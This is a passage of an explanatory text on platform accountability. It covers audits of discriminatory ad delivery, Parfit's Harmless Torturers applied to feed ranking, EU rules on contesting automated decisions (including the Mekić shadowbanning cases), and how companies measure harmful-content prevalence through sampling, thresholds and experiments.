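Facebook told advertisers the gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. To infer race, Ali and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter records, which list it, to build an audience. The white voters in this audience lived around Raleigh and Wilmington, and the Black voters lived in other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. When Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen the ad, the researchers could infer that the person was Black. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, and the researchers couldn't classify those by race.

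Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook to the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. Facebook had recently said that the US housing department, which was suing it, had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part in discrimination.

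The researchers also ran identical ads with different daily budgets. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budget and under 45% at the highest. An employer with little money could therefore show its ad mostly to men without making any choice about gender.

In another experiment, the researchers ran ads with photographs they had made 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Some of the photographs were stereotypically masculine and others stereotypically feminine. When the ads targeted all US adults, men made up about 60% of the audience for those with masculine images and about 45% for those with feminine images. A reviewer who compared the ads would have seen no difference, but Facebook's software evidently detected one.

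A skewed audience isn't always unfair. More men than women may want to work as lumberjacks, and Ali and colleagues say they can't tell how job ads in general are delivered. A later audit made differences in interest a less likely explanation by comparing much more similar offers. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired ads for three for-profit colleges with ads for three public ones. Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges in the US and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have also been accused of targeting minorities, and research has linked them to lower earnings and more loan defaults. The researchers suspected that Meta's software had learned the historical racial pattern and would repeat it.

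The researchers chose colleges that admit a large share of applicants and teach online, so that qualifications and distance would matter little. Both ads in a pair had similar wording and showed a campus or a logo. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $50, and the audience was half Black and half white. The researchers tested each pair twice, swapping the areas from which they drew Black and white voters, in case location was affecting the results.

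In all six tests, the ad for the for-profit college reached a higher share of Black users, and in five the difference was statistically significant. For one pair of colleges, the gap was 7 percentage points in one test and 11 when the researchers used the colleges' real ads, which included students' faces. The researchers also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment or marketing. For one of them, 52% of the people who saw its ad were Black, compared with 44% for the public university it was paired with.

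Gaps of this size are hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample. If each ad reached 1,500 people, about half of them Black, a 7-point gap would give a z-score of about 3.8. If each ad reached only 100 people, the z-score would be about 1, which chance alone often produces.

Imana and colleagues call their result racial discrimination and argue that it could make Meta liable under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes whatever their cause. Meta would then have to justify the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't control for everything, such as how well people already knew each college. Still, the pairs are close enough that differences in taste seem a weaker explanation than for lumber jobs. Meta has since extended its remedy for skewed housing ads, explained in a later section, to job and credit ads, but the remedy didn't cover education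 ads when the researchers ran their tests.

### Who answers for a tiny contribution?

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that people can act wrongly even if no single decision does noticeable harm. McMahan restates the case with small changes in *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers* (2021).

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with a button that gives one victim a thousand electric shocks. Each shock is imperceptible alone, but together they cause agony, so each torturer is plainly doing something terrible. Then someone rewires the buttons so that each gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. When all the torturers press, the victims suffer exactly as before, but each torturer can now say that no victim would have noticed if he hadn't pressed his button. Parfit thought these "Harmless Torturers" were acting just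 as wrongly as before.

He offered two explanations. One is that each torturer makes a thousand people's pain very slightly worse, which adds up to a great deal of suffering. This explanation works only if pain can get worse without the person noticing, which many people doubt. The other is that each torturer takes part in something terrible that the group does together.

To separate the two explanations, Parfit imagined a single torturer who adds one imperceptible shock to pain that comes from natural causes. The group explanation doesn't imply that this torturer acts wrongly, because he isn't part of a group, but Parfit believed that he does. In the first printing, Parfit still recommended the group explanation as less controversial. In a later printing, he said he preferred to appeal to the effects of single acts, because he couldn't see why it should matter whether the rest of the pain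 came from other people or from nature.

McMahan agrees that working together isn't what matters, but he thinks the sum of suffering can't be the whole answer either. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand *different* victims, so that a million people each feel one trivial pain. Each person causes as much total suffering as in a version of Parfit's case with barely perceptible shocks, but McMahan's case seems much less bad. He thinks it matters greatly that a Harmless Torturer knowingly adds to severe suffering in particular people.

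A platform has a weaker excuse than the Harmless Torturers, who are a thousand separate people, because one company's software picks all 720 of Ana's videos. The company resembles the original torturer, who gives all thousand shocks to one victim, so it can't excuse the total by pointing to how little each video does. The people who made the videos have a better claim to that excuse, since each may have contributed only one. On McMahan's view, showing that Ana also saw diet videos on other apps wouldn't help the company much, because if it knew that, it was knowingly adding to a harm already under way.

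McMahan's distinction also suggests that skewed ads are worse when the same people keep losing out. Missing one job ad does Ana very little harm. If similar predictions keep other job ads from her all year, she may miss out on a job.

Unlike his million trivial pains, the voting message has a large effect on a few people rather than a tiny effect on everyone. If each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being swayed, most do what they would have done anyway, and 50,000 do something else entirely. If a similar message led 50,000 people to skip a vaccination, some of them could become seriously ill.

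Unlike the torturers, who know what their buttons do, a platform may not know the total effect of its feed. That only partly excuses a company that has the data and has chosen not to examine it.

### When to multiply a small effect

Parfit could stipulate that the shocks in his thought experiment add up. On a platform, small effects may cancel out, fade, or never have existed, and multiplying an uncertain estimate of a small effect by 50 million gives a large total that is just as uncertain.

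Multiplying an average effect by a number of people is legitimate if a sound experiment measured that effect on the outcome that matters, among people similar to those being counted. The uncertainty must be multiplied by the same number. A claim based on one lab experiment with students, or on clicks when the question is about votes, does not meet these conditions. In the 2010 experiment, adding friends' faces raised clicks on "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points but raised actual voting by only 0.39.

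Random effects largely cancel out. If a fair coin toss decided whether each of 50 million ad impressions went to a man or a woman, the two groups would typically end up about 7,000 impressions apart. If each toss had a 50.05% chance of favouring men, the expected gap would be 50,000. The larger the volume, the more a consistent bias outweighs accidental differences.

The average effect in a randomised experiment can hide harm, because opposite reactions offset each other. If a message makes 25 million people slightly more likely to vote and another 25 million less likely by the same amount, the average effect is zero, even if the second group consists entirely of one party's supporters.

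Multiplying an uncertain effect by a large number of users gives an uncertain total, as the voting experiment shows. The 95% confidence interval around 0.39 points runs from about 0.06 to 0.72, so the estimate of 60,000 direct votes could be from about 9,000 to 114,000. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). They expected a smaller effect because campaigns were already urging everyone to vote. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08% for those assigned to get both a banner and posts about friends who had voted, and 73.91% for those assigned to get neither.

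That 0.17-point difference could have been due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for who had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated the direct effect at about 90,000 votes, and the interval implies a range of roughly 11,000 to 160,000. Adjusting for past behaviour is a standard way to reduce noise, but a result that depends on it is not very secure. Three of the original researchers also worked on the repeat, so it isn't a fully independent check. Together the two experiments make a small positive effect likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

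Multiplying an effect by the number of times each person sees something is much riskier than multiplying it by the number of people. Ten reminders can't make someone vote ten times, and people may start to ignore a message they keep seeing. Repetition can also make each viewing more harmful. For someone with an eating disorder, the hundredth diet video could do more damage than the first. Only a study that varies how much people see can show how repetition changes the effect. The voting experiments tested reminders on a single day, so they provide little evidence about years of ranked feeds. The experiments from the 2020 US election, covered below under company monitoring, changed the feed itself.

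The TikTok figures need the most caution. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. In some of its own tests, watching videos made a test account's feed only 1% to 2% less similar to a control account's, and liking videos didn't reduce the similarity at all. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* reported strong amplification, but the two papers measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a figure from a handful of bots in one month is not a sound basis for estimating the effect on every teenager on the app the next year.

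## Which single decisions a person can contest

European Union law lets people contest some of the decisions that software makes about them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whether a person can contest a decision depends on how seriously it affects them. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), it depends on why a platform restricted a post or an account. The AI Act requires human oversight of systems used for certain purposes. Ordinary feed ranking and most ads fall outside these protections, however large their combined effect.

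### When a decision is serious enough

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone.

The first is to show that no person took a real part in the decision. A company can't avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. Under European regulators' guidance, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In principle, this requirement closes the loophole that Green found in many human oversight policies.

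The decision must also have a legal effect or affect the person in a "similarly significant" way. Cancelling a contract or denying someone child benefit has a legal effect. The standard example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The regulators consider whether a decision could strongly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

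If a decision meets both conditions, the article prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. So the law can allow software to make even serious decisions alone, with a person intervening only when someone asks.

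Feed ranking meets the first condition, since nobody at X looks at Ana's feed before she does. The second is much harder to meet. The regulators say an ad normally does not meet it if the ad is for a mainstream fashion shop and is aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are probably interested in clothes. An ad for a high-interest loan might meet it if a platform kept showing the ad to someone it knew was in financial difficulty.

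The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, returned to the subject in a consultation draft. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) list several things to consider about an ad:

- how intrusive the profiling is, including whether a company tracks people across websites and devices
- what the people concerned expect and want
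- how the company delivers the ad
- whether it uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities

The assessment can cover a single delivery of a single ad. The draft is more tentative about feeds, saying only that "it cannot be excluded" that showing someone specific content through a recommender system is an Article 22 decision, especially when the consequences can be serious. Advertisers have an interest in a narrow reading, and their trade association, IAB Europe, objected to the passage on ads. It also complained that the EDPB had drafted the guidelines without involving the authorities that enforce the DSA.

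Even on a broad reading, Article 22 would do little for Ana. The shoe ad plainly isn't significant. The job ad that went to Ben might have been, since the regulators say that denying someone an employment opportunity can qualify. But losing one auction is very different from being refused by an employer, and Ana doesn't know that it happened. The DSA requires platforms to explain, with each ad, the main reasons a person is seeing it, so Ana gets no explanation for an ad she didn't see.

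Article 22 concerns "a decision", and none of the 720 exercise and diet videos has a significant effect on its own. To contest them, Ana would have to persuade a court to treat a month of recommendations as one decision.

### An attempt to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new wording would set out when companies may use solely automated decisions. It would also let a company claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

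The proposed change to Article 22 soon met resistance among member state governments in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating there appeared to drop it. The omnibus's two main parts, on AI and privacy, then proceeded separately, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part on 7 May 2026. Article 22 still had its original wording in mid-2026.

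### Five days out of the search results

A Dutch court applied the article to a social media account. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and PhD student, posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. His post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and hid his account and posts from search results. X didn't tell him, and he learned of it from users who couldn't find him. Five days later X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him.

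Mekić asked X what data it held about him and whether it had made automated decisions. X referred him to its privacy policy, so he went to court. On 4 July 2024 the Amsterdam district court ruled largely in his favour (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024).

X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the parameters of the detection system. The court disagreed because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict this particular account. Under Article 22, a decision counts as human only if a person with the power to change the outcome reviews the particular case, so system-level oversight such as setting parameters is not enough.

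The court found the effect on Mekić significant for two reasons. He used his account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his work. X might also have reported him to an American child protection organisation, which could have led to a criminal complaint and trouble entering the United States. The court counted these possible consequences even though X denied making a report and the court saw too little evidence of one to order X to disclose data about it.

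The ruling therefore doesn't make every loss of visibility significant. Someone who posts about football for fun, and whose hidden post raises no suspicion of a crime, couldn't rely on either reason. The court also accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform, and did not hold that X had been wrong to restrict the account. It criticised X for failing to inform Mekić, who should have learned of the restriction when X imposed it so that he could object.

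The court gave X a month to provide the information, including its log of actions taken on his account, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. He had not asked for the algorithm, and the court noted that his right of access didn't extend to it.

X handed over the log with large parts blacked out, claiming trade secrets. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full version and rejected most of these claims, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X had mostly pointed to general risks instead of showing how disclosing a particular entry would cause harm. It could still withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since spammers' bots could exploit knowing how quickly its systems respond.

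A Belgian court had applied Article 22 to a similar restriction a month before the first Amsterdam ruling. In 2021 Meta had reduced the reach of a politician's Facebook page, deleted some of his posts and put warnings on the page. Stolle (2024) explains in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* that the Ghent Court of Appeal found that only the reduced reach affected him significantly. The reduced reach applied to everything he published on the page and limited his ability to spread political messages, whereas each deletion, though harsher, affected only one post.

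Meta could in principle rely on its contract with the politician, since it needs to enforce its rules to keep users safe. But no person was involved in the restriction and he had no way to contest it, so Meta lacked the safeguards that Article 22 requires. The court awarded him the cost of ads he had bought in 2021 to reach his own followers.

Both men needed an audience for their work. The more people's work depends on being seen, the more easily they can show a significant effect, so most users have a weaker claim than politicians and professionals.

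### Reasons and complaints under the DSA

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform must generally give a user a clear and specific explanation when it removes or demotes their post, suspends their account or stops payments to them because it considers their content illegal or contrary to its terms. The user doesn't have to show that the restriction was significant. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual rule applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the outcome.

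Mekić brought a separate case under this article, and the district court ruled on it the day after its GDPR decision. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, reports that the court found X's first two replies too vague to meet Article 17. The court also found that X's help centre didn't give users an effective way to contact the company. It awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had claimed for the days when he didn't get the visibility he was paying for. It didn't order X to explain the restriction, because X had already done so. Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this was the first ruling to apply Article 17 to shadow banning, the practice of reducing a user's visibility without telling them.

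Under Article 20 of the DSA, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely solely on automated tools to make it. The original decision can be fully automatic. The rule also allows an LLM to draft the answer and a moderator to approve it, which carries the usual risk of automation bias. The DSA doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each complaint.

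A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to an independent dispute settlement body, though the settlement body's decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the year to March 2026 it took cases about removed posts, pages and groups, about suspended accounts, and about posts that might break the rules but that platforms had left up.

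That last category matters to people who see a post as well as to those who write one. If Ana reports the stranger's political provocation as illegal and X leaves it up, she can complain about that decision, but not about X putting the post at the top of her feed. Whoever wrote the news article in third place can't complain about its position either, because X didn't lower it for breaking a rule. Neither viewers nor authors have a right to an explanation of a particular result of ordinary ranking, although platforms have to describe in general terms how their recommender systems work.

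### Demoted, or just ranked low?

The DSA lets authors contest a decision to demote a post for breaking the platform's rules, but not a low ranking that results from the model predicting few people will like the post. Authors can't easily tell which happened, because all they see is a small audience. The difference isn't always clear inside the platform either.

Take the provocation again, which scored 0.41 in the invented example and came first in Ana's feed. The news article scored 0.17. Several changes could push the provocation below it:

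| What changes | New score of the provocation | What its author gets under Articles 17 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A filter decides that the post breaks a rule, and the software keeps only 20% of its score | 0.08 | An explanation and a right to complain |
| People at X lower the weight on replies from 5 to 1 | −0.07 | Nothing |
| The model predicts a 0.3% chance that Ana will report the post, instead of 0.1% | −0.06 | Probably nothing |

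The third change is the hardest to classify. Users often report a post because they think it breaks the rules, so a model that predicts reports is partly predicting rule violations. A platform could go further and give the model a filter's estimate that a post is hateful, as one input among thousands. If a higher estimate lowers the post's score, one could argue that the platform has demoted the post for breaking a rule, because it would have ranked higher without the estimate. The platform could answer that it never decided that the post broke a rule, and that the model had merely learned that people don't enjoy such posts.

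A company that wants to avoid notices and complaints therefore has a reason to build its rules into the ranking model instead of applying them afterwards. A regulator could test for this by recalculating scores without the filter's estimate and checking which posts move substantially, but an individual author can't.

The politician in Ghent ran into this problem. Meta said it had lifted his restriction at the end of 2021. His reach had recovered somewhat but was still well below its 2020 level, so he argued that the restriction continued. Meta replied that reach also depends on ranking, which is based on the type of content, how often someone posts and how followers respond, and that a platform-wide change in 2021 had reduced the distribution of social content. Stolle reports that the court found this persuasive and ruled that he hadn't proved his case. Meta may well have been right, but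 the politician had only his audience figures, which would have looked much the same under either explanation.

Extending the right to all ranking would remove the distinction between ranking decisions it covers and those it doesn't, but it would produce far too many notices, because every post except the top one ranks below another. A narrower reform could cover lasting reductions in an account's overall reach, whatever the cause. A platform would then have to explain, for example, why an author's audience had fallen by half for three months. This would help in cases like the one in Ghent, though the explanation might often be that the model had changed and nobody knew exactly why this author had lost reach.

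### The AI Act's list

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most direct legal requirement for human oversight. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

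Article 14 addresses the companies that make and use these systems, and gives an affected person no right to demand a review. It also applies only to systems the law classes as high-risk, many of them because they have a listed sensitive use, such as in education, credit or policing.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to expand the AI Act's list of high-risk systems to include recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to suggest user-generated content. The final law leaves them out. For AI built into very large platforms' services, it relies mainly on the Digital Services Act, which requires those platforms to assess and reduce risks.

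If Parliament had prevailed, platforms would still not have needed a person to check each feed, because oversight only has to be proportionate to the risk and the setting. With too many feeds to check in the time available, the power to reverse an output would have been useful mainly for switching off a faulty model or correcting an obvious failure. The larger change would have been requiring platforms to name people responsible for overseeing recommender systems and give them the means to do it.

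The list includes AI systems intended for recruitment and expressly mentions placing targeted job ads. A tool built to find candidates for employers clearly fits. A general ad delivery system that chooses between Ana and Ben fits less clearly, because much depends on what its maker intends it for. Meta could say that its system delivers ads of every kind, and a regulator could answer that Meta knows which of them are job ads. The list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a feed designed to hold their attention would not ordinarily qualify.

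None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the AI part of the omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for the systems on this list until December 2027.

### What correcting one error achieves

Legal scholars disagree about how much effort should go into individual complaints. The debate is mainly about content moderation, but it is also relevant to demotion, which involves both moderation and ranking.

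*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that lawmakers wrongly imagine platforms as courts that judge one post after another, and so respond to mistakes by giving users more rights of appeal. Douek thinks that at the scale and speed of a large platform, this produces "accountability theatre" instead of accountability. She argues that lawmakers should concentrate on the important decisions, which people make earlier, when they design the system.

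Ari Waldman reviewed her article for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend one another's work. Waldman explains that a moderator can restore a post on appeal, but whatever caused the mistake, such as poor training or design, remains and causes the next one. In Mekić's case, X restored his visibility after five days, but that alone wouldn't stop a filter that reacts to certain words from hiding the next person who criticised the same law. X told him that it continued to adjust its systems to prevent such incidents, but didn't say what it had changed.

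Waldman's alternatives include employees whose only job is to argue for fair moderation and who are protected from departments with other priorities. Companies would also disclose underlying data and have the entire system audited. But Waldman warns that such measures can become theatre too, because a company can fill in risk assessments as mechanically as it answers appeals.

In her 2023 reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick disputes Douek's account of other scholars. Douek attributes the courtroom picture to a body of research but cites only eight works for it. Klonick, who wrote one of them, says none describes moderation so simply and researchers have treated it as a complex system for two decades. If lawmakers are preoccupied with famous cases, she would sooner blame the media or the lawmakers themselves than scholars.

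Her other objection, which matters more for policy, is that individual decisions are part of the system, so nobody can understand it while ignoring them. Presenting appeals as the old approach and systemic regulation as the new one could strip users of protections that took years to win. Klonick is also wary of Douek's proposed government agency, which would oversee the least visible parts of how platforms handle speech.

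Klonick and Douek are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Klonick agrees that the problems are systemic, and she quotes Douek's call for the tools of reform to be "expanded beyond individual error correction", which doesn't require abolishing appeals. Their remaining dispute is mostly about where lawmakers should put their effort and how far they can trust a government agency with speech.

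Appeals also matter for reasons other than improving the system. X's software linked Mekić to child abuse because of a post about privacy law. Even if the filter were right 99.9% of the time, he would have good reason to want an explanation and a person willing to hear his side. On this view, a platform that exercises power over someone owes that person reasons, just as an employer or a public office does. The argument is strongest for accusations and lost livelihoods, and weak for minor ranking decisions, such as showing a holiday photo third instead of second.

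The DSA requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These figures are easy to misread. Suppose a platform demotes a million posts in a month, 50,000 of them by mistake, and users contest 10% of the mistaken demotions and 1% of the correct ones. The platform receives 5,000 justified complaints and 9,500 unjustified ones. If its staff judge every complaint correctly, they reverse 34% of the decisions they review, although only 5% of all demotions were mistakes. The other 45,000 mistakes stand because nobody complained. If the platform made its complaint form harder to find, it would reverse fewer decisions without making fewer mistakes.

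That supports Douek, since appeals corrected only a tenth of the errors and another 50,000 will occur next month. But suppose someone studies the 5,000 reversed decisions and finds that 3,000 involved the same misunderstood word. If the other errors follow the same pattern, fixing the filter would prevent about 30,000 wrongful demotions a month, six times as many as the appeals corrected. The appeals would then be more useful as evidence than as individual remedies, which supports Klonick's view that single cases help people understand the system. This works only if someone is responsible for looking for patterns and has the authority to change the filter.

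People who complain may also differ from most users. Mekić was writing a doctoral thesis on automated decision-making, and it took him two and a half years to win access to most of X's records about a five-day restriction. Users who don't speak the platform's main languages, or who never learn that their posts were demoted, will rarely appear in the complaint figures. To find their problems, a company also has to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

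## How companies monitor the whole: samples, metrics and experiments

A company can estimate how often its software goes wrong by having staff label a random sample of impressions. The estimate covers the whole service, including mistakes that nobody reported or contested. To learn whether the software causes a problem, the company can show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Both methods are easy to use on services that make billions of decisions a day, but they cover only what the company has chosen to measure.

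### Estimating billions from a sample

The usual measure is prevalence, the share of all impressions that fall into a defined harmful category. Facebook (2019) compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A count of removed posts can't replace prevalence. Facebook (2021) reported that over 97% of the hate speech it removed was found before users reported it, but acknowledged that this figure doesn't measure what the company misses.

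Suppose 0.05% of impressions on X contain harassment, and X wants to estimate that figure to within 10%, so between 0.045% and 0.055%. The number of impressions its staff must label is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

Here p is the prevalence, r is the relative margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. With p = 0.0005 and r = 0.1, the sample size n is about 768,000 items. At 30 seconds per item, fifty people could label them in about a month. By comparison, glancing at every feed on Twitter would have taken 2.3 million people every day.

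The total number of impressions doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only when the sample is a large part of the whole. Even on a service with just 10 million impressions, the margin of error would be only about 4% narrower. Rarity matters much more:

| Prevalence | Labels needed for a 10% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7,300 |
| 0.5% | 76,000 |
| 0.05% | 768,000 |
| 0.005% | 7.7 million |

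A sample may not contain a single case of a very rare harm. If labellers find none in n random impressions, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of finding none. So if they find no case in 3 million impressions, the rate could still be one in a million, which is 1,000 cases a day on a service with a billion daily impressions.

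Meta therefore publishes only an upper limit for the rarest violations. In its example, the limit for terrorist propaganda is 0.04%, which would mean up to 400,000 impressions a day on the same service.

Companies can save labels by looking harder where violations are likely. Suppose a filter marks 1% of impressions as risky, and 4% of those break a rule, compared with 0.01% of the rest. A simple random sample of 10,000 impressions would contain about five violations. If labellers instead take 5,000 impressions from each group, they will find about 200 among the risky ones. They then weight each group by its real share of impressions:

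0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.05%

This estimate is as precise as one from a simple sample of about 24,500 impressions. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the impressions that the filter classified as safe, where 5,000 labels may include one violation or none.

Pinterest uses a similar method every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A post's chance of selection rises with its number of impressions and its risk score. For three policies, selecting posts this way raised the share of violations in the samples six- to elevenfold. The prevalence calculation then corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

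At Pinterest, an LLM labels more than a million items a day, and people check a random sample of its labels. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each of the three policies, Pinterest can usually detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence, and the system alerts an employee when a change is large enough. Prevalence was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports, so reports alone would have been a poor guide to what users were seeing.

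### When the labels are wrong

Labelling mistakes can distort the result more than a small sample does. Suppose X's labellers catch 90% of harassment and wrongly label just 0.1% of harmless posts as harassment. If the true prevalence is 0.05%, they will report

0.90 × 0.05% + 0.1% × 99.95% ≈ 0.145%

That is almost three times the true figure, because harmless posts are so much more common that even rare mistakes about them outnumber the real cases. A larger sample would only give the same wrong answer more precisely. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

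true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false positive rate)

This gives the right answer if X knows both error rates exactly. But if X thought the false positive rate was 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would drop to 0.028%, little more than half the true figure. Pinterest prefers to leave its main metric uncorrected and monitor the error rates separately. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes come more from labelling quality and shifts in what people post than from sampling error.

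Meta sometimes has two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement. Changes in how people label can still look like changes in the service. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, so the earlier figure was presumably too low, and users may have been seeing the same amount as before.

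In the same report, Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. The next edition, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the drop to using LLMs to close gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but if Meta introduced AI measurement on schedule, it changed how it removes such posts and how it counts them at about the same time. An LLM that misses a certain kind of image when removing posts might also miss it when labelling the sample, and the published figure would then improve more than the service did. Having people independently label part of the sample would show whether this had happened.

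### One threshold, billions of decisions

Thresholds, the scores above which software acts automatically, strongly affect how much harmful material reaches users. People choose a threshold once, and the software applies it to every case.

Jeff Horwitz described one such choice in a November 2025 Reuters article, which appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to internal documents he obtained, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%.

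To illustrate the effect of such a number, suppose the software accurately estimates that 1,000 advertisers each have a 97% chance of being scammers, 2,000 an 85% chance and 4,000 a 50% chance.

| Ban at or above | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Scammers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 970 | 30 | 3,700 |
| 80% | 2,670 | 330 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 4,670 | 2,330 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold for a ban from 95% to 80% would remove another 1,700 scammers, but also 300 honest businesses. A 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving nineteen scammers in place, since 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. At 80%, the ratio is four to one. Someone reviewing a single ad could judge whether it looked fraudulent, but not whether the company had chosen a sensible ratio.

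Meta made advertisers who looked suspicious but fell below the threshold pay more to win ad auctions. It called these surcharges "penalty bids". Reuters doesn't give Meta's actual formula, but the auction formula from earlier shows how a penalty could work. Suppose a suspected scammer bids $4, the predicted chance of a click is 2%, and the quality score is 0.01. The ad's total value is 0.09, which beats the running-shoe ad's 0.065. If Meta counted only half the bid, the value would fall to 0.05 and the shoe ad would win, unless the scammer raised the bid above $5.50. Users would see fewer scam ads, but Meta would earn more from each one that still won.

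Meta estimated in its documents that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, worth about $7 billion a year to the company. It also projected that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in eighteen months, and that tests of the penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

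Those figures don't show how many scam ads people still see. Reports can fall because there are fewer scams or because people stop reporting them. Reuters found a 2023 document in which staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages. Meta later said it had removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them. The 92% figure has the same weakness that Facebook identified in its hate speech figure. Publishing the prevalence of scam ads, with a description of the sample, would be more informative.

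### Testing a change before launch

Prevalence can change for reasons unrelated to the software. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to events in the world. A company needs a randomised test to isolate the effect of its own changes.

Suppose people at X want to raise the weight on replies again. They give the new weight to a random 1% of users and keep another 1% on the old one. After two weeks, the first group has spent 2% more time in the app than the second, but harassment's share of its impressions is 6% higher. Companies usually choose a few metrics that a change should improve and others, called guardrails, that it must not make much worse. If X had set a guardrail allowing harassment's share to rise by at most 3%, the new weight would fail the test, and somebody would have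 to make an explicit exception to launch it.

Measuring a guardrail in every test can be expensive. In Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, employees of Pinterest calculate that labelling a separate daily sample for every version in every experiment would take about a billion labels a year for each category of content. Pinterest instead uses scores that its models have already given each post. Staff divide the scores into ranges and use the daily labelled sample to estimate what share of impressions in each range really belongs to the category. For each group of users in a test, the software then calculates

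prevalence = (share of impressions in range 1 × true rate in range 1) + (share in range 2 × true rate in range 2) + …

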